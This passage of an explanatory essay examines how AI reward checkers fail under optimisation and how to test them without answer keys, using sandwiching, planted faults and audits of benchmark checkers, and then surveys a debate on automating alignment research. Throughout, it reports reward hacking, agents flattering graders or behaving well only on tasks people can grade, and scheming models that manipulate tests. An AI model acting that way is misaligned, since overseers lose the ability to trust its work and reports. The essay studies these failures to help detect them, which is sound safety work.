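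The benefit to accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report that average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.3% with the checker alone to 53.3%, although the individual scores they list for the checker alone average 48.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Two other models gained 2.0 and 3.0 points on average. Answer keys did not guarantee stability either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the checker's rewards, training ran for about 360 steps before responses that had degenerated in other ways began to pass the answer-key check. Training collapsed within the next five updates.

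The problems that had answer keys were a random sample of the training set. The company could not get answer keys for a random sample of designs, but it could mix patches into the training of a model that writes designs. The hidden tests would then discourage the model from exploiting the reviewer on patches, but the reviewer alone would still score its designs. Kimi K2's critic updates likewise rely on verdicts from other kinds of task, and Kimi Team did not isolate the effect of those updates.

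*Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that a developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct the training updates for them. But measuring those rates requires trusted verdicts, and the rates can change as the system learns.

### Remedies that work without one

The company can always optimise less, by sampling fewer candidates, stopping training early or penalising large changes to the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. It is hard to know when to stop, because the checker's score usually keeps rising after true quality peaks. Cheng and colleagues, for example, reported the best checkpoint from each run, but they needed answer keys to identify it.

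Changing how training uses the checker's scores can delay collapse. Cheng and colleagues' training collapsed after 25 training steps when the reward was the sum of a solution's step scores. A run that based the reward on the lowest step score instead lasted 270 training steps.

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that, for each of two judges, 1% of all candidates contain an error but still get a perfect score, and the system picks only candidates that both judges score as perfect. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a batch of 400 has a 4% chance of containing a flawed candidate that passes both, compared with 98% for one judge. If a tenth of the flawed candidates that pass one judge also pass the other, the chance is 33%. Judges trained on similar data may share most of their mistakes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a run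 in which an agent's real success peaked and then fell while the checker's score kept rising. Training several checkers on different parts of the data did not help, because all their scores rose together. A judge kept out of training can also rescore the results as a test.

Developers can refresh a checker without an oracle if they have another source of labels. Kim and colleagues kept retraining their critic, partly because a writer that improves can use advice that was once too difficult for it. A language model judge supplied their labels, so retraining keeps the critic up to date but also optimises both critic and writer against that judge.

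*ScalePRM* (2025) produces labels for mathematics by using more computation to check each solution. A model trained with the resulting step-by-step checker averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for one trained with answer keys and 33.5% for one trained with a checker that judged only the outcome. The form of the feedback therefore mattered as well as the source of the labels. Using the extra checking directly as a reward made training unstable. For design documents, more computation could uncover a contradiction that a quick reading missed, but it cannot supply a fact that the document leaves out.

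## Testing a checker without an answer key

No test suite can score the reviewer's verdicts on design documents, but the company can get trustworthy verdicts on some related work. It can use work that has an answer key and hide the key from the reviewer, ask people who know more than the reviewer's users, see how old designs turned out, or plant faults itself. Each method covers only part of the work the reviewer would face in use.

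### Hiding an oracle

The easiest test is to keep a task's ground truth out of training and use it only to score the checker. Researchers did this when they trained checkers on mathematics and tested them on law and history.

Each test of this kind covers only one change of task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests running a series of them. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. A developer can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3. The company could likewise train its reviewer on patches and test it on configuration files and database layouts, which automatic tests can still check. A steep fall in accuracy would suggest that the reviewer may also do badly on design documents.

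This test's weakness is that tasks with oracles are not a random sample. They have oracles because someone could specify what counts as correct, and that may also make them easier to judge by reading. The company also still has not measured the term in the domain-change bound that depends on verdicts on designs.

### Experts who grade afterwards

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts judge difficult work with an AI system's help, and experts then grade the same work. The non-experts represent people in a future where nobody has the expertise to judge the work unaided. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk by Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, presents sandwiching as one of the two established ways to measure progress on such tasks. *Automation collapse* describes a variant in which the graders have extra context.

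For design documents, junior engineers could judge each design with and without the reviewer's comments, and engineers who have run similar systems for years could supply the final verdicts. A second group of experts, judging independently, would show how much agreement is realistic. The company could then calculate

share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (second experts − unassisted)

where each term is a rate of agreement with the first experts. If the rates are 72% for assisted junior engineers, 60% for unassisted ones and 90% for the second experts, the reviewer closes 40% of the gap. The company should also measure the reviewer alone. If its own verdicts agree with the experts 80% of the time, the junior engineers are often overruling it when it is right.

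Researchers can also create weak judges by restricting capable ones. In a project that Leike describes, one model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a small checker learned to tell them apart. People then had only 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training progressed, their verdicts became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. But people who are short of time may make different mistakes from people who lack knowledge.

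Leike points out that sandwiching stops working once no better-informed person is available. Experts can also be wrong, as they were about several of the proofs that GPT-5 rejected. Sandwiching can show that a checker brings non-experts closer to expert verdicts, but if the checker raised a correct objection that the experts had missed, it would be counted as an error.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some work that can't be checked now can be checked later. For example, a replication, which repeats a study with new data, can test a checker's earlier judgement of the original paper. But replications can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a set of findings are real, and replications confirm 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. A checker that knew exactly which findings were real would match only 87.5% of the replication results, so a score of 80% would be close to the practical limit.

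In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposes a way to test a model without waiting for outcomes. A developer leaves everything after 2020 out of the model's training data, then tests whether it can forecast later events and discover later research results. The test works only if no later material has leaked into training.

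The company's archive of old designs contains outcomes only for designs that somebody built. If engineers rejected the worst proposals, a reviewer that would have approved those too could still match the record well. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a design that cannot survive a tenfold rise in traffic looks sound if the rise never comes.

### Near-misses with a known status

Developers can avoid waiting by building faulty work themselves. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a system that reads a task for AI agents and writes a program to check attempts at it, without seeing a correct solution. To evaluate these programs, the researchers compared the programs' verdicts with those of existing benchmarks' official checkers. They first had to find out whether the official checkers were right.

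When a task came with a reference solution, they altered it mechanically. Leaving out a required step or slightly changing one value produces a near-miss, which should fail. Adding something harmless, such as an extra look-up, produces an equivalent solution, which should pass. An attempt that does nothing should normally fail.

One altered attempt comes from a simulated bank, where a customer asks about a rebate and the agent asks for her date of birth to confirm her identity. The faulty version omits only the agent's call that records the identity check and the system's response to it, so the bank's database lacks the record. A checking program written by the same model without Veritas's additions accepted the faulty version because the conversation contained a date of birth.

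Tests of this kind exposed faults in the official programs of all six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues audited.

| Benchmark | How it checks work | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference | Accepts a near-miss on 33 of 146 tasks. On 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work on 27 of 82 tasks |
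| DeepSWE (programming) | Hand-written checks | Gives full marks on 36 of 106 tasks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | A language model | Changes its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, and rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Tests of the final files | Accepts a defective result on 6 of 66 tasks |
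| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | Tests of the final files | Accepts a defective result on 3 of 70 tasks |

On the 33 customer-service tasks in the first row, the official program caught an average of only 53% of a task's near-misses. In Agents' Last Exam, one program gave full marks to an agent that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A checker trained on these programs' verdicts would learn to accept the same kinds of wrong answers.

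Altering a correct solution does not always make it wrong. Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined those 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement, while only ten revealed a gap in the tests. A developer who labelled every altered solution as wrong would have incorrectly counted the other 34 as test errors.

A test of a checker needs equivalents as well as near-misses, because a checker that rejects everything catches every near-miss. On Terminal-Bench, the programs that Veritas wrote rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of the altered solutions that the official tests also rejected. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, a problem that a test made up entirely of faulty work would not have revealed.

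Design documents rarely come with a reference solution, and the company may not know whether an old document was sound. Leike notes that planting a flaw still gives a usable label, because the altered version is very likely worse than the original. The checker then has to identify the worse of the two versions. Leike and Zhang et al. both warn that planted flaws may not represent natural ones.

### Judges outside training

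A checker can pass all these tests and still fail when a system optimises against it. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots, from human reviewers to learned reward models. Every agreement rate they collected was measured on behaviour that nobody had produced by searching for high scores. The rates therefore do not show how reliable a verifier would be as a training reward.

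Even without such a search, an agreement rate measured on one kind of input may not hold for another. Wan and colleagues cite a system whose verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and model-generated video of the same tasks.

To detect exploitation, they propose scoring a system before and after training, both with the verifier that supplied the reward and with a panel of verifiers that training never used:

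share of gain confirmed = rise in the panel's score / rise in the training verifier's score

If the training verifier's score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.60 to 0.70, the panel confirms a third of the gain. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training verifier's rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training verifier's score has barely changed, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both rises as well. They also recommend labelling outputs from the start and end of training in the same way, to find out whether the verifier's error rate has grown.

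Researchers at the investment company Vanguard have tried re-scoring by outside judges. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better passages. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric, which a language model applied during training.

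Two models from other families then rated the final answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric. When each answer drew on three retrieved passages, the average rating, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, was 74.3 for a system trained without the rubric and about 75.5 for systems trained with it. With ten passages, the average was 75.3 without the rubric and between 75.9 and 76.2 with it. Both models rated every system trained with the rubric higher than the one trained without it, so the gain probably does not come from quirks of the model that applied the rubric.

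The gain is small, and the outside judges saw the correct answer to each question. The training reward also used correct answers, to check whether the retrieved passages contained them. The experiment therefore shows that a gain can persist when the judges change, but not that the judges would have judged as well without an answer key. A panel judging design documents would have no answer key, and its members could all approve the same fault.

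### A test for the design reviewer

The company can combine several of these methods into one test. It takes 500 of its own unpublished design documents and makes two versions of each. An engineer plants a fault in one version, for instance by reversing two operations so that a crash loses an order, and makes a harmless edit of similar length in the other. In half the pairs, the engineer writes the edits so that the faulty version looks more conventional than the sound one.

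Another 60 pairs come from real failures. Each pairs the original design of a system that later failed because of a fault visible in the document with a copy in which an engineer has corrected only that fault. The original also gets a harmless edit, so that both versions contain new wording.

Two senior engineers who did not write the edits then decide which version of each pair is faulty, without seeing the intended answer or the reviewer's scores. They can build prototypes or run load tests if they can't tell from reading. The company drops any pair on which either engineer disagrees with the intended answer, and reports how many it dropped. At half an hour per pair, grading the planted faults takes 500 hours of senior engineers' time.

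The reviewer scores each version separately and gets a pair right if it gives the sound version the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The company compares the reviewer with the same model before training on patches, and with a copy trained on the same patches but with the test results shuffled. The copy gets the same practice at reading patches and giving verdicts, but it can't learn from the shuffled results which patches work.

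Suppose one of two reviewers is right and the other wrong on 30% of pairs. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy is then about five points either side. With 60 pairs it is about 14 points either side, so the real failures can expose only a large disagreement with the planted ones. The company should decide in advance how to read the possible results, for example:

| Reviewer trained on test results | Untrained model | Shuffled labels | Further finding | Conclusion |
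|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 60% | 60% | Similar gain whether the sound version looks conventional or not, and a gain on real failures | Evidence of transfer |
| 68% | 60% | 67% | – | Most of the gain came from practice, not from the test results |
| 68% | 60% | 60% | 90% when the sound version looks conventional, 46% when it does not | The reviewer learned to prefer conventional designs |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | – | Evidence against a useful gain |

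If the company also wants to use the reviewer to choose among AI-written designs, it needs a second test. For each of 50 requests, a model could write 32 designs, and engineers could grade the one the reviewer scored highest and one picked at random. If the highest-scoring designs contain as many faults as the random ones, the reviewer is useless for selection, however well it did on the pairs.

Passing both tests would cover only faults that the company's engineers can plant or recognise.

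### Relying on transfer to judge AI safety research

The same limit is central to a dispute about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Several AI companies plan to have AI agents do much of this research, and somebody will have to judge the results. Some of the work can be checked with metrics. A 2026 Anthropic study of such agents uses one for each of ten alignment failures, such as following malicious instructions hidden in a document. But no metric shows whether today's honesty tests would still be informative for a much more capable model.

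Clymer responds to the worry that people who cannot do this research themselves would train AI agents to repeat their mistakes persuasively. His argument runs as follows:

1. Graders do not need correct opinions about the conclusions. They need to recognise good ways of improving beliefs, such as updating properly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties.
2. Developers can train agents on questions about which graders have no strong views, for example how student loan policy affects university enrolment.
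3. Agents that are dangerous must already be able to handle complex tasks, so developers can assume that ability carries over from gradable work to ungradable work. The open question is whether the agents will report what they find honestly.
4. They will do so if they start out making a sincere effort at their work, as most people do, and remain that way as the tasks get harder. Agents could monitor one another for signs of change.
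5. Relying on such agents is then no worse than relying on the people they replace.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Clymer accepts that flattering the graders is consistent with the training, that it could be the default result, and that developers need further research to rule out serious misalignment. His proposed test on results from after 2020 can show that agents can do research, but it is weaker evidence of their honesty on questions that nobody can check.

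Readers of his post raised other objections. One said the danger is bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer answered that training would teach agents to find such errors, at least to the extent that people can identify them. Another argued that agents might have unstable goals that depend on their surroundings, rather than being either sincere or plotting, so a group of them could drift unpredictably. Clymer replied that people are like this too, and that human institutions still tend to correct themselves over time. The critic countered that we have long experience of how people's goals change, but no such experience with AI systems.

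Another objection applies to every test that hides an oracle. An agent that can tell whether people know how to grade a task could behave well only on the tasks they can grade. Preventing this might require withholding so much knowledge that the agent could no longer do useful research.

Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a physics textbook by checking its claims or by considering who wrote it and how it was peer reviewed. The two kinds of evidence interact. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because an ordinary suspect could hardly invent so much consistent detail, but the same alibi would be weak evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

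People can judge the outputs of AI research directly or with help from other AI systems, but Carlsmith doubts that such help would let ordinary crowdworkers assess new work in string theory. When people can't judge outputs reliably, developers must rely more on understanding how the model generalises. They can study its behaviour in tests such as the physics series, and use tools that reveal what it is trying to do. A model that deliberately manipulated the tests would undermine the behavioural evidence.

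Carlsmith is more optimistic about experiments on AI models, which resemble ordinary science, than about alignment research that neither experiments nor mathematics can check, which resembles philosophy. People have a good record of telling strong work from weak in science and a poorer one in philosophy. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Those methods must themselves be tested, and a series of checkable tasks cannot rule out a model that, like the human simulator, gives the answers graders would approve.

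### Errors that add up

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. In Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they set aside the possibility of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a hidden goal, by the agents doing the research. They argue that well-meaning agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong:

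1. The research must end in an overall estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming.
2. Reaching that estimate involves tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers must infer how a system would behave in dangerous situations from indirect tests, and combine many results that share assumptions.
3. Agents trained on human approval will make the errors that people are least likely to notice. Some will be unlike human errors. An agent might, for instance, name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
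4. Most sciences correct such errors through later results. In this case, the later result could be the release of a dangerous system.

Shared assumptions can be a large problem even if each result is sound. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 20%, and each of ten papers reports evidence that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If we treat the papers as independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems work, that the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong after everyone has read the papers, and that the papers provide no evidence either way if the theory is wrong. The probability is then about 2%, roughly 80 times higher.

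Bowkis and colleagues discuss training on easier tasks as one of two possible solutions. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned the wrong thing, and developers cannot check this without a way to judge the new tests. The other solution is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. But some of the smaller judgements remain difficult, and existing methods cannot reliably recombine results that share uncertainties.

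This argument challenges Clymer's comparison with human researchers. Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder for reviewers to find, so more could remain in AI research after review. Clymer's conditions would exclude agents that mainly seek approval, but sincere agents that share training data could still make the same mistake. Carlsmith's division of the field partly answers this problem, because experimental results can expose some errors, but he agrees that a flawed safety assessment could leave no chance to try again.

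Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that transfer works, and several of the tests they propose could show whether it does. In one, non-experts judge work that experts can grade. In another, agents tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Agents could also forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine correlated evidence. In a fourth test, one team could use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with its own AI assistance. All four tests need answers that people already have or can obtain, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods tested on systems weaker than people may stop working on stronger ones.
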